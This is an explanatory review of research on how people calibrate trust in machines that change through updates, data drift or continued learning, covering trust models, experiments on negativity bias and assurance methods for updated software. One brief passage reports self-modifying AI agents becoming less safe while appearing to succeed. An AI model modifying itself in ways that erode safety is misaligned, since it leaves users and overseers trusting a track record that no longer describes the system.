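# How people adjust their trust in machines that change, and why a record of reliability may not be enough

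## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide whether to leave a task to a machine, and whether they decide well. It began with the operators of industrial plants, aircraft and ships, and now also covers medical software, cars that steer themselves and AI models such as chatbots. People usually come to trust a machine by using it and watching how it performs, which assumes that it will keep behaving the same way. This assumption now fails for many machines, because their makers update their software, retrain them on new data or let them keep learning while in use.

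Suppose a driver has spent a year with a lane-keeping system, which steers a car so that it stays between the lane markings. She has learned that it copes with motorway bends and rain, but that it loses the markings at one junction near her home. One night she lets the car install an update, and in the morning the dashboard and controls look the same. If the update made only a small change to the display, nearly all of what she learned still applies. If it replaced the software that finds the lane, much of it may not, and she may have no way of telling which happened. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) make the general point that users learn over time when a system's outputs are dependable and where its weaknesses lie, and that after an update this knowledge may fit only the earlier system.

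### Four terms that come apart

Most of this research starts from an engineering definition of trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. The agent can be a person or a machine. Someone who has nothing at stake, or who knows for certain what the machine will do, does not need to trust it.

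By defining trust as an attitude, Lee and See take a position in an older dispute about what trust is. The most widely used definition of trust between people, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some other writers define trust as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Factors such as workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in her own skill also affect what she does, so a researcher who defined trust as behaviour could not separate the effect of trust from the effects of those factors.

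Reliance is the act of accepting a system's advice or leaving it in control. A driver may trust her lane-keeping system and still steer by hand on a short trip because switching it on isn't worth the trouble. A delivery driver whose employer insists on the system may rely on it all day without trusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, makes the same distinction. It treats trust as a person's perception of a system and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record case by case.

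The remaining two terms describe the machine. Reliability is the share of occasions on which it does its task correctly, and international standards require that share to refer to a stated period and stated conditions. Trustworthiness covers all the properties that make trust in a system well placed, whether or not anybody trusts it. Ferrario and Hatherley include reliability among these properties, alongside transparency, privacy, security and the possibility of human oversight. A lane-keeping system would be very reliable but not very trustworthy if it held its lane on 999 bends out of 1,000 and switched itself off without a warning sound on the last one.

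A person's trust or reliance can also fail to match what the machine is like. A passenger who was in the car for the one failure in 1,000 may never trust the system again, even though it is highly reliable. A buyer who has read only the advertisement may trust a system that does not deserve it. Reliance does not match reliability when a driver never learns to switch on an excellent system, or when an exhausted driver leaves a poor one running because there is no better option. If the car turns lane-keeping on at every start, a driver who never changes the setting relies on it regardless of how trustworthy it is.

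*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2025) calls a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements there. It calls a system trustworthy without qualification only when it meets the user's requirements in every scenario its designers meant it to handle. On this view, the driver's system could be trustworthy on the motorway and untrustworthy at her junction on the same day, with the same software.

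### Calibration, over-trust and under-trust

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Over-trust, where trust exceeds capability, lies above it, and under-trust, which they call distrust, lies below. High trust is therefore not good in itself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) judges calibration by whether trust and reliance track the system's actual capability under the conditions users meet.

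Both over-trust and under-trust can cause problems. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Liebherr and colleagues describe a milder form of under-trust, in which people keep a system switched on but micromanage it and end up with more work than before.

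Trust that matches capability on average can still be wrong in particular cases, which Lee and See describe using the terms resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. The driver shows functional specificity if she trusts the lane-keeping but doubts the automatic parking in the same car. *Feature-Specific Trust Calibration in Physical AI Systems* (Stocker, Richter and Ebinger, 2025) provides some evidence that people do this. It found that users' trust differed significantly from one AI feature to another and shifted as they gained experience.

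An update mainly tests the temporal specificity of a person's trust. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows capability from moment to moment, and when it is low, trust responds only to long-term change. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay. During that delay, the driver's trust is still based on the system as it was before the update.

A stricter requirement than a match is that the system's trustworthiness causes the trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the literature on automation counts trust as appropriate when it meets this requirement. The difference matters when a system changes. Suppose the new lane-keeping software is, by luck, exactly as good as the old. The driver's trust still matches, so it is calibrated in the simple sense, but nothing about the new software produced it. She would have set off with the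 same trust if the software had been much worse.

Calibrated trust also does not guarantee good decisions about when to rely on a machine. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, so reliance is judged case by case. If a decision aid is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a user believes exactly that, her trust is well calibrated. But if she accepts all 100 recommendations, she over-relies in ten cases, because she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how often people follow it. Such a study may therefore present a finding about reliance as a finding about trust.

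### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that people can base trust on into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended. These correspond roughly to the ability, adherence to acceptable principles, and goodwill that people look for in one another. Comparing purpose to goodwill needs care because Lee and See hold that automation has only its designers' intentions.

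After a year, the driver has mostly performance information, which is the record of successes and failures she has seen. If she also knows that a camera finds the lane by looking for painted lines, she has process information, and can predict trouble in snow before she has ever driven in it. If the manual says that the system is for motorways, she has purpose information, which gives her a reason to switch the system off in town even if it has worked well there so far.

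People can trust a machine before they have any record of its performance. Lee and See discuss an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with a high level of trust based on its purpose. People also infer one basis for trust from another, for example when they conclude from a good record that the method behind it must be sound. Such inferences are useful, but they can make a driver feel she understands a system when she has only seen a long run of successes.

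An update can affect the three bases of trust differently. New software may leave the system's purpose unchanged but leave the driver with an outdated idea of its process and a performance record that describes the old version. Lee and See observe that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several bases and fragile when it rests on one. It is harder to say whether understanding why a system acts can replace knowledge of what it has done before, and the answer depends on what there is to understand about the system.

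### How a system can change

How the driver should adjust her trust depends on what has changed, but she will respond only to what she can notice, so her actual adjustment often differs from the right one.

In the simplest kind of change, only reliability changes: the system does the same job in the same way but succeeds more or less often. Liebherr and colleagues mention repairs and the ageing of sensors and other hardware as causes. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which a repair restores the system's capability, from chronic ones, such as software bugs, which lower it permanently. Users can notice a change in reliability only through the system's errors, which are poor evidence of change when they are rare. If a lane-keeping system fails on one bend in 1,000, a driver who takes 500 bends a month will see a failure about every two months. If the failure rate doubles, she will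 see about one a month, and it may take her most of a year to distinguish that from bad luck. Improvement can be even harder to notice. Lee and See note that people can observe automation that carries out actions, such as controlling a pump, only while they rely on it. Someone who has stopped relying on such a system therefore can't see that it has improved.

A system's surroundings can change while the system stays the same. A driver can see that it is snowing, but some other changes are invisible to the user. Engineers call it data drift when the inputs a model receives, or the relation between those inputs and the right answers, move away from the conditions under which the model was developed. A hospital's patients may slowly come to differ from those whose records were used to train a diagnostic model, and no single doctor would notice. Users seldom see the checks for drift that Ferrario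 and Hatherley describe, in which engineers compare recent data with a reference set, often the training data, and investigate when the difference passes a threshold.

An update replaces some or all of the system at once. It can alter reliability, but it can also bring a change of function, meaning a change in what the system does or how it does it. The new version might succeed as often as the old one but fail in different places, in which case the driver's knowledge of her bad junction is out of date. If the car displays a message, she can notice that an update took place, but she may not be able to tell what it changed. Ferrario and Hatherley list three obstacles: nobody may have recorded the relevant information, the user may be unable to get it in time, or she may have it in a form she cannot use.

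When an AI model runs on a company's servers, users may not even get a message saying that it has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. They distinguish changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it, such as its standing instructions, its safety filters or the rules that route a request to one model or another. Either kind can alter what users get. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" without a break since May 2024, but has used several successive models under that name. Its change log mentions such an upgrade, but a user who saw only the name had no sign of it. Only two of the nine companies published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently referred to.

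*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a change in xAI's model Grok 4. In October 2025, the web version's scores on a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2; higher scores meant that the model validated the claims more. Two weeks later, the web scores ranged from 70 to 75, although there was no documented change of version. The average through xAI's programming interface was 24.8 both times. The paper concludes that xAI had quietly changed the website's configuration. The unchanged interface average supports that conclusion, but the only public hint about the cause was a post, shared by Elon Musk, about new standing instructions. An ordinary user might have noticed that the answers had become steadier, and people tend to take steadiness for reliability.

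Some systems learn while in use, so they change without a distinct update that could be announced. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes traditional automation, which repeats tasks under fixed rules, from AI, which can deal with uncertainty and unfamiliar situations. Not all AI keeps learning after its release, but when it does, users deal with a slightly different system each day. Developers can set limits in advance on how far the learning may go, though this helps regulators more than users. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that two installations of what looks like the same system may also behave differently because they receive different local data. A colleague's good experience at another hospital is then weaker evidence about the system in one's own. A user might notice the accumulated change by comparing today's outputs with saved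 ones from a year ago, but few people keep them.

Finally, a system can gain a capability or adopt a new strategy. Abraham and Bucknall count access to new tools among the changes that companies make around a model, and they propose that new capabilities should be one of the reasons to tell the public. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of software that moves from supporting a decision to making it. A user will probably notice a new capability when she first sees it work, but she will have no track record for it, however long she has used the rest of the system.

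The driver may not notice a new strategy at all. Suppose her car's old software followed the painted lines, and the new software follows the car in front where the lines are faint. On most roads, both methods steer the same course. The software's performance record would show no change, and she would have no reason to revise her trust until the car in front pulled onto the hard shoulder and hers followed.

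## How people learn to trust a machine by watching it work

A driver learns a little more about her lane-keeping system each time it takes a bend. To find out how much one success or failure changes her trust, a researcher has to ask her about it repeatedly. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) note in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most studies instead measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. A single measurement cannot show whether a person's trust is rising or falling.

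### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray published the classic experiment with repeated trust ratings in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Lee and Moray made a pump respond inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault.

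The two faults seem to have differed in length. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, report that the pump failed for one trial on one day and for all trials on another. If so, the second fall in trust reflects repeated failures, and only the first shows how an isolated fault affects trust.

From the ratings, Lee and Moray built a time-series model, which is an equation that predicts each value in a sequence partly from earlier values. It has this form:

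trust(t) = φ₁ · trust(t−1) + A₁ · performance(t) + A₁φ₂ · performance(t−1) + A₂ · fault(t) + A₂φ₃ · fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, performance is the plant's output, and fault is the size of any pump fault. φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and φ₂ and φ₃ account for the previous trial's performance and fault. a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

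Lee and Moray limited the equation to one trial back because adding earlier trials did not make the model fit the data any better, according to Raeth and Reising's 1998 US Air Force report, *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, which Lee and Moray both reviewed. Raeth and Reising used a longer memory when they adapted the model to combat pilots, but they took that idea from the literature and had no new measurements to support it.

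A fault can still affect trust for several trials in a model with such a short memory, because each trial's trust includes part of the previous trial's. If φ₁ were 0.8 and a fault lowered an operator's trust by two points, then, leaving aside the term for the previous trial's fault, 1.6 points of that loss would remain after one more trial and about 0.7 after five, even if the pump worked perfectly throughout. This fits the results of the first of four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), in which the effects of faults spread over several trials.

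In Lee's other experiments, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. Operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so they collected less evidence about the controllers they trusted.

The 1992 ratings may follow the plant's performance more closely than trust normally would. Lee and Moray told participants they would assess the plant's performance on four criteria: predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that this wording could have led people to tie their trust ratings to performance and disregard outside causes.

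### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Yang and other researchers later described three patterns in how trust changes. Continuity means that trust at one moment depends strongly on trust the moment before. Negativity bias means that one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it. Stabilisation means that an average person's trust settles as she keeps using the same machine.

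A simulated drive roughly shows the three together. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed people a recording of an automated car passing through ten junctions and asked them to rate their trust after each. At some junctions the car braked hard close to the stop line instead of slowing down smoothly. Trust rose over the first few junctions, dropped sharply at the first hard stop, and then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. Later hard stops had a smaller effect.

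These averages hide large differences between people. Liu and colleagues divided the 138 participants whose data they analysed into a "confident" and a "skeptical" group. The confident group began with more trust, lost it more slowly and had more during the recovery.

Early evidence for negativity bias came from experiments in which failures were rare. Manzey and colleagues, for instance, found that trust fell sharply after one or two failures among 20 successes. People might react less strongly once they are used to failures, so Yang and colleagues tested a machine that failed more often.

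Their 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, a participant saw two pictures and chose the one she thought she had seen before. A decision aid then recommended one of the two, she made her final choice, and the computer told her whether it was correct. Finally, she rated her trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it failed.

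The average change in trust depended on the aid's advice and on the participant's own answers:

| Aid's advice | Participant's first answer | Participant's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |

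When the participant's own answers were the same, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice did, even though the least reliable aid was wrong in 12 of its 40 trials.

The table also shows two influences on trust that are unrelated to how often the aid was right. One is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Participants who had the right answer and then received wrong advice lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up wrong but only 3.7 if they kept their answer, even though the advice was equally bad in both cases. Yang and colleagues found no similar effect for right advice, where the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 was not statistically significant.

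Participants chose whether to follow the wrong advice, which weakens the evidence for outcome bias. Those who followed it may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose.

The other influence is a contrast effect, in which people judge one thing differently because of something they saw just before it or beside it. Here, participants compared the advice with their own first answer. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when that answer was wrong, but by only 1.2 when it was right. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the first answer was right, but this difference was only marginally significant.

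Yang and colleagues consider both influences irrational. That seems fair if trust should depend only on reliability, since a correct recommendation counts the same whatever the user thought beforehand. But Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's goals, which makes the contrast effect easier to defend, because an aid that corrects a user's mistakes helps more than one that confirms what the user already knew.

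Despite these influences, participants with more reliable aids ended up trusting them more. After the last trial, trust averaged 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. Reliability had no significant effect on the size of individual changes in trust. Users of the least reliable aid ended with the least trust because they had seen the most failures.

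### A model that adds up successes and failures

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) built the three regularities into a model that predicts a person's trust from the machine's record. They measure trust on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and assume that it follows a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine the distribution's shape. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean, it becomes narrower as α and β grow.

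A person starts with the values α₀ and β₀, which represent the attitude she brings to the machine. Each success adds a fixed weight, wˢ, to α and leaves β unchanged. Each failure adds another fixed weight, wᶠ, to β and leaves α unchanged. After task number i, the model's prediction of her trust is the mean of the new distribution:

trustᵢ = αᵢ / (αᵢ + βᵢ)

Suppose the driver starts with α = 3 and β = 1, which puts her trust at 0.75, and a failure weighs twice as much as a success (wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 2). After eight good bends, α is 11 and her trust is 11/12, or about 0.92. On the ninth bend the system loses the lane markings, which raises β to 3 and lowers her trust to 11/14, or about 0.79. One more good bend raises it only to 0.80. She needs 22 good bends in a row to get back to 0.92, because the failure tripled β and α must triple too. If failures and successes had the same weight, she would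 need 11.

Stabilisation follows from the same arithmetic. If the driver had reached 0.92 after a much longer record, with α = 110 and β = 10, the same failure would have lowered her trust by less than 0.02. When the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, her trust gradually approaches a fixed value:

long-run trust = r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

If failures weigh twice as much as successes, this value is 0.82 for a machine that is right 90% of the time, 0.67 for one that is right 80% of the time and 0.54 for one that is right 70% of the time. These figures are fairly close to the final ratings in the picture experiment, although the two-to-one weighting is only an illustration and 40 trials are not the long run. In both the calculation and the experiment, trust settles below the machine's reliability. This is not necessarily under-trust, because a person who marks 82 on a trust scale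 may not mean that she expects 82 successes in 100.

The model also helps separate negativity bias from surprise. If successes and failures have equal weight and a person's trust is at 0.8, a failure will lower her trust four times as far as a success would raise it, because she already expected success. The three-to-one difference in the picture experiment therefore does not prove that people give failures too much weight. Better evidence comes from Guo and Yang, who fitted the model to people's ratings and so estimated the weights separately from the size of the changes. The failure weight was generally larger than the success weight.

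Those ratings came from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, in which they steered four drones and checked the drones' warnings of possible threats. Guo and Yang used the Beta model to predict each person's trust from the results of the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's equation, which Guo and Yang adapted to use the same information, had an error of 0.101. The Beta model's error rose to 0.085 when people gave a further rating only every 25 trials.

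The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called the people whose trust followed the expected pattern "Bayesian decision makers". They also found "oscillators", whose trust kept rising and falling, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

As an alternative to the Beta model, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a set of simple linear equations with a switch between them, so that trust can respond to good and bad performance at different rates. Each supervisor has their own coefficients, which allows for the differences between people that Guo and Yang observed.

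### When feedback does not change a belief

In the Beta model, every result changes trust at least slightly, but people's reports often do not change at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju show this in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses data from their earlier experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

In that experiment, 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed that the AI would be correct in future, which measures belief about its reliability rather than trust itself.

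The researchers compared these reports with what a person would believe if she counted the evidence consistently:

belief = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is her belief at the start of the task, c is the number of correct answers since then and f is the number of wrong ones. S is the number of observations her starting belief counts as, so someone with a high S needs a lot of evidence to change her mind. The formula is the same as the Beta model's with both weights set to 1.

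On average, people moved their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required. Biswas and colleagues found that this average combines many reports that did not move with a smaller number that moved nearly the full distance, so it does not show that everyone learns too cautiously. The reported belief did not change at all in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. In the trials where it did change, it moved about 95% as far as the formula required.

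The 95% figure covers only the trials in which people changed their reports, so it leaves out any change in belief too small for them to bother reporting. It therefore does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they start to learn. An unchanged report could mean that the person's belief stayed the same, that she rounded her answer, or that she had grown tired of the slider, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

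People were more likely to change their reports when the result was further from what they had expected. Some people never changed their reports in all 30 trials, and surprise does not explain why, since the results they saw were about as surprising as everyone else's. At the start of a task, both groups' beliefs were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. By the end, the error of those who changed their reports had fallen to about 21 points, while the error of those who never did was still about 30.

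Biswas and colleagues conclude that calibration can fail in three ways. Feedback may leave a person's belief unchanged, move it in the right direction but too little, or change it without changing what the person does. They propose studying these as separate problems and did not measure how common each one is. A driver whose belief hasn't changed may need a clearer summary of her system's failures. If she already knows about the failures but relies on the system as before, she needs help acting on what she knows.

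In the original experiment, people who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were more likely to let it decide. This link was strongest for grammar and weakest for questions about images, where people already left so many decisions to the AI that stronger belief could hardly increase their reliance.

### What these models assume about the machine

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability stays constant, and they name this as a limitation of their model. The order of results therefore does not affect final trust in the Beta model. Twenty successes followed by five failures produce the same final trust as five failures scattered among twenty successes. This is reasonable when the results come from a stable process, such as repeated tosses of the same biased coin. But if the machine may have changed, five failures in a row at the end are a warning, and the model gives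 them no extra weight. The model also continues to count the machine's old successes in full after a change, which slows any correction.

The comparison formula in the belief experiment counts evidence in the same way. A participant who gave more weight to the AI's latest answers because she suspected it had changed would appear to be reasoning incorrectly, even if her suspicion was reasonable.

In Lee and Moray's equation, the influence of old results fades as long as φ₁ is below 1, so predicted trust can rise or fall as a machine gets better or worse. But the coefficients stay the same throughout, and the equation distinguishes faults only by their size. A fault from a worn pump and an equally large fault from new control software would lower predicted trust by the same amount, although only the second is a reason to doubt the whole record.

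The models also assume that people find out whether the machine succeeded. Guo and Yang assume that each task is clearly a success or a failure and that the person learns the result immediately. The driver can see at once whether her car has stayed in its lane, but a doctor who follows a diagnostic system's advice may wait months to learn whether it was right, or never find out.

Finally, both Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model leave out what people learn by watching how a machine works. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid of circles alongside a software agent that differed from trial to trial in how many of the targets it reported and how it moved. Its strategies included going back and forth in rows and wandering at random. In an earlier analysis, Dekarske and Joshi had found that people trusted an agent more when it reported more of the targets and when its strategy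 was easier to follow. In both models, a change of strategy would affect trust only once it affected the system's results.

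## Why a track record says less once the system has changed

Neither the Beta model nor Lee and Moray's equation has a term for an update. A driver whose trust followed either of them would carry everything she had learned about her old lane-keeping software over to the new. The argument against doing that has three steps:

1. Past outcomes are evidence about future ones only if both come from a stable process.
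2. A change of function may end that stability.
3. The old record therefore supports the new system only as far as there is reason to think the two alike.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants, railways and driverless cars face the same problem. They often have years of experience with one version of a system and must decide how far it supports confidence in the next. Their work helps show when a track record is good evidence about a changed system and when people read too much into it.

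### Does the process have to be stable?

A stable process is like an urn that always holds the same mixture of white and black balls. Each use of a machine is a draw, and a black ball is a failure. The more draws a person sees, the better she can estimate the mixture. Schäbe and Braband (2015) note in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that most recent attempts to judge a product by its service record have relied on elementary models of this kind, which place very restrictive requirements on the product.

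The most important requirement is that the mixture stays the same. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that the usual statistical methods require the probability of failure to be the same in the period being predicted as it was when the data were collected. Taken strictly, an engineer would have to start testing from scratch whenever the system or its surroundings change.

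*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses an invented example to show how narrow a stable process can be. In the example, a safety monitor decides whether a driverless car should brake. Salako and Muhammad count only its decisions at junctions with traffic lights, in a city, on dry days, at 10–15 metres per second and with version 5.2 of the software. Decisions at a slightly higher speed belong to a separate record, and so would decisions by version 5.3.

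The urn model also assumes that each draw is independent of the one before. A car's successive decisions rarely are, since the road looks much the same from one moment to the next. This matters less than it might seem, because an assessor can build doubt about independence into the estimate, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does.

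Dismissing a track record after any change would still throw away useful evidence. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a record of past use counts only if it concerns an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. They agree that after even a small change, past uses are no longer samples of the process the engineer wants to predict. But small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

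Some processes also change in predictable ways. Brake pads become more likely to fail as they wear down, but a mechanic who knows the rate of wear can still use their record to predict how they will perform. The first step of the argument should therefore be weaker: past outcomes are evidence about future ones if there is a known link between the processes that produce them, the simplest link being that the process stays the same.

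### When a change breaks the link

Many updates, such as one that changes only the colour of a dashboard symbol, leave this link intact. Correcting a known fault usually makes a system better, and Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that an assessor can start by assuming a correction is more likely to help than to harm.

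The effects of a change are hard to predict from its size or intention. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a more reliable component can make a whole system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs from it. They also mention the inertial platform that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. The engineers had good experience with the platform, but they wrongly believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

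Systems that learn in use raise a further problem, because the experience that builds their record can also change them. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents that modify themselves, reports that agents with experience only of harmless tasks became more vulnerable to attack on later high-risk tasks. Someone who watched the harmless tasks would have seen a growing list of successes while the agent became less safe. Another agent, SEAgent, completed 39.5% of the tasks in a safety test unsafely before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. The survey found similar declines in safety for every kind of self-modification it examined, though most of the evidence came from text and code.

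### Alike, or only no worse?

Saying that an old record supports a new system "as far as the two are alike" doesn't explain how to measure that support. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for how engineers should argue that a system is safe, uses the example of an oracle, a program that checks whether test results are correct. The oracle has performed well on a previous version of the system, and a critic might ask what that has to do with the current version. The answer depends on how much more probable the good performance would be if the oracle is sound for the current version than if it is not. If it would be equally probable either way, the old result is no evidence that the oracle is sound for the current version.

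Requiring the two versions to be alike is also stricter than necessary, because the driver only needs the new one to be at least as good as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues calculate what follows if an assessor is fairly sure of this. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can justify and the calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

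In one of their examples, she is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before anyone tests the new system, the most pessimistic estimate of its failure probability is about 11%, roughly a hundred times the figure for the old one. Nearly all of that comes from her 10% doubt, which allows for a new system that fails every time. After ten failure-free tests, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.1%. Ten tests alone would show little, but they make a totally broken update very unlikely, and the old record then counts for much more.

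More tests cannot bring the estimate below 0.1% in this example, because the assessor has claimed nothing stronger about the old system. The 90% confidence is also a judgement. Littlewood and colleagues chose their figures arbitrarily and knew of no case where an assessor had put a number on that confidence in practice.

Littlewood and colleagues also prove that even if an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old, she will still be too optimistic if she starts with the beliefs she held about the old version and updates them as test results arrive. In one of their examples, after 100,000 failure-free tests, the pessimistic estimate is about 26 failures per million uses, while carrying the old beliefs forward would give about 9 per million by the usual Beta calculation.

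The reason is that failure-free tests make very bad systems less likely, which normally makes very good ones more likely. But the update may have turned a very bad system into a mediocre one, and a mediocre system can also pass many tests. The driver makes the same mistake when she keeps adding successes to her old total after an update, even if she is right that the update did no harm.

### The cost of a long record

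If the update did make the system worse, a long record makes the driver slow to find out. A calculation with the Beta model, using hypothetical numbers rather than experimental data, shows how slow. Two drivers start with α = β = 2, and each success or failure has a weight of 1. One has seen 200 successes and the other only 10. An update then lowers the system's reliability to 50%, and both drivers see ten successes and ten failures.

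| | 200 earlier successes | 10 earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the update | 202/204 ≈ 0.99 | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |
| Estimate after 20 more uses | 212/224 ≈ 0.95 | 22/34 ≈ 0.65 |
| Actual reliability after the update | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The experienced driver has seen the system fail ten times in 20 uses and still expects it to succeed 95% of the time. She would need about 460 uses of the new version to lower her estimate to 65%, which the newcomer reached in 20. Negativity bias would help her only a little. If each failure counted twice, her estimate after the 20 uses would still be 91%, while the newcomer's would be 50%.

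This would not be an error if the machine had stayed the same. Ten failures in 20 uses would then be extraordinarily bad luck, and the 200 successes would be a good reason to expect fewer failures in future. The experienced driver's estimate is wrong only because it includes 200 results from software that is no longer in her car.

### Discounting old results

An obvious remedy is to give old results less weight, but there is little sign that people do so quickly on their own. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people do not update their trust rapidly by default and that trust can lag well behind a change in the system. They note that most of these studies used machines of constant reliability, so the conclusion is partly an extrapolation.

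Even a person who discounted old results perfectly would pay a price in precision. Suppose the driver judges her system only by its last 20 uses. After 20 uses of the new version, her estimate contains nothing from the old one, which is a great improvement on the table above. But 20 uses are a small sample. The standard error of an observed success rate, which is the typical size of its random variation, is:

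standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n)

If a system's true reliability r is 0.9 and a driver uses it n = 20 times, the standard error of the observed success rate, √(r(1 − r)/n), is 0.067, or nearly 7 percentage points. The driver would often see a success rate of 85% or 95% when nothing had changed.

If she took four failures in 20 uses as a sign of trouble, she would raise a false alarm about 13% of the time when reliability was still 90%, and miss a fall to 80% about 41% of the time. A window of 200 uses would cut the standard error to about 2 points, but some results from before an update would then stay in the window until she had used the system 200 more times. Any fixed window has this trade-off, and it discards old results just as quickly after a harmless update, when they are still good evidence, as after a harmful one.

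It makes more sense to discount the record when there is reason to think the system has changed, and by an amount that fits the change. If the experienced driver counted each of her 200 successes as a tenth of a success once she learned of the update, her estimate after the same 20 uses would be 0.73. That is still too high, but much closer to 0.50 than 0.95 is. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, though, and she can apply the discount only if she knows about the update.

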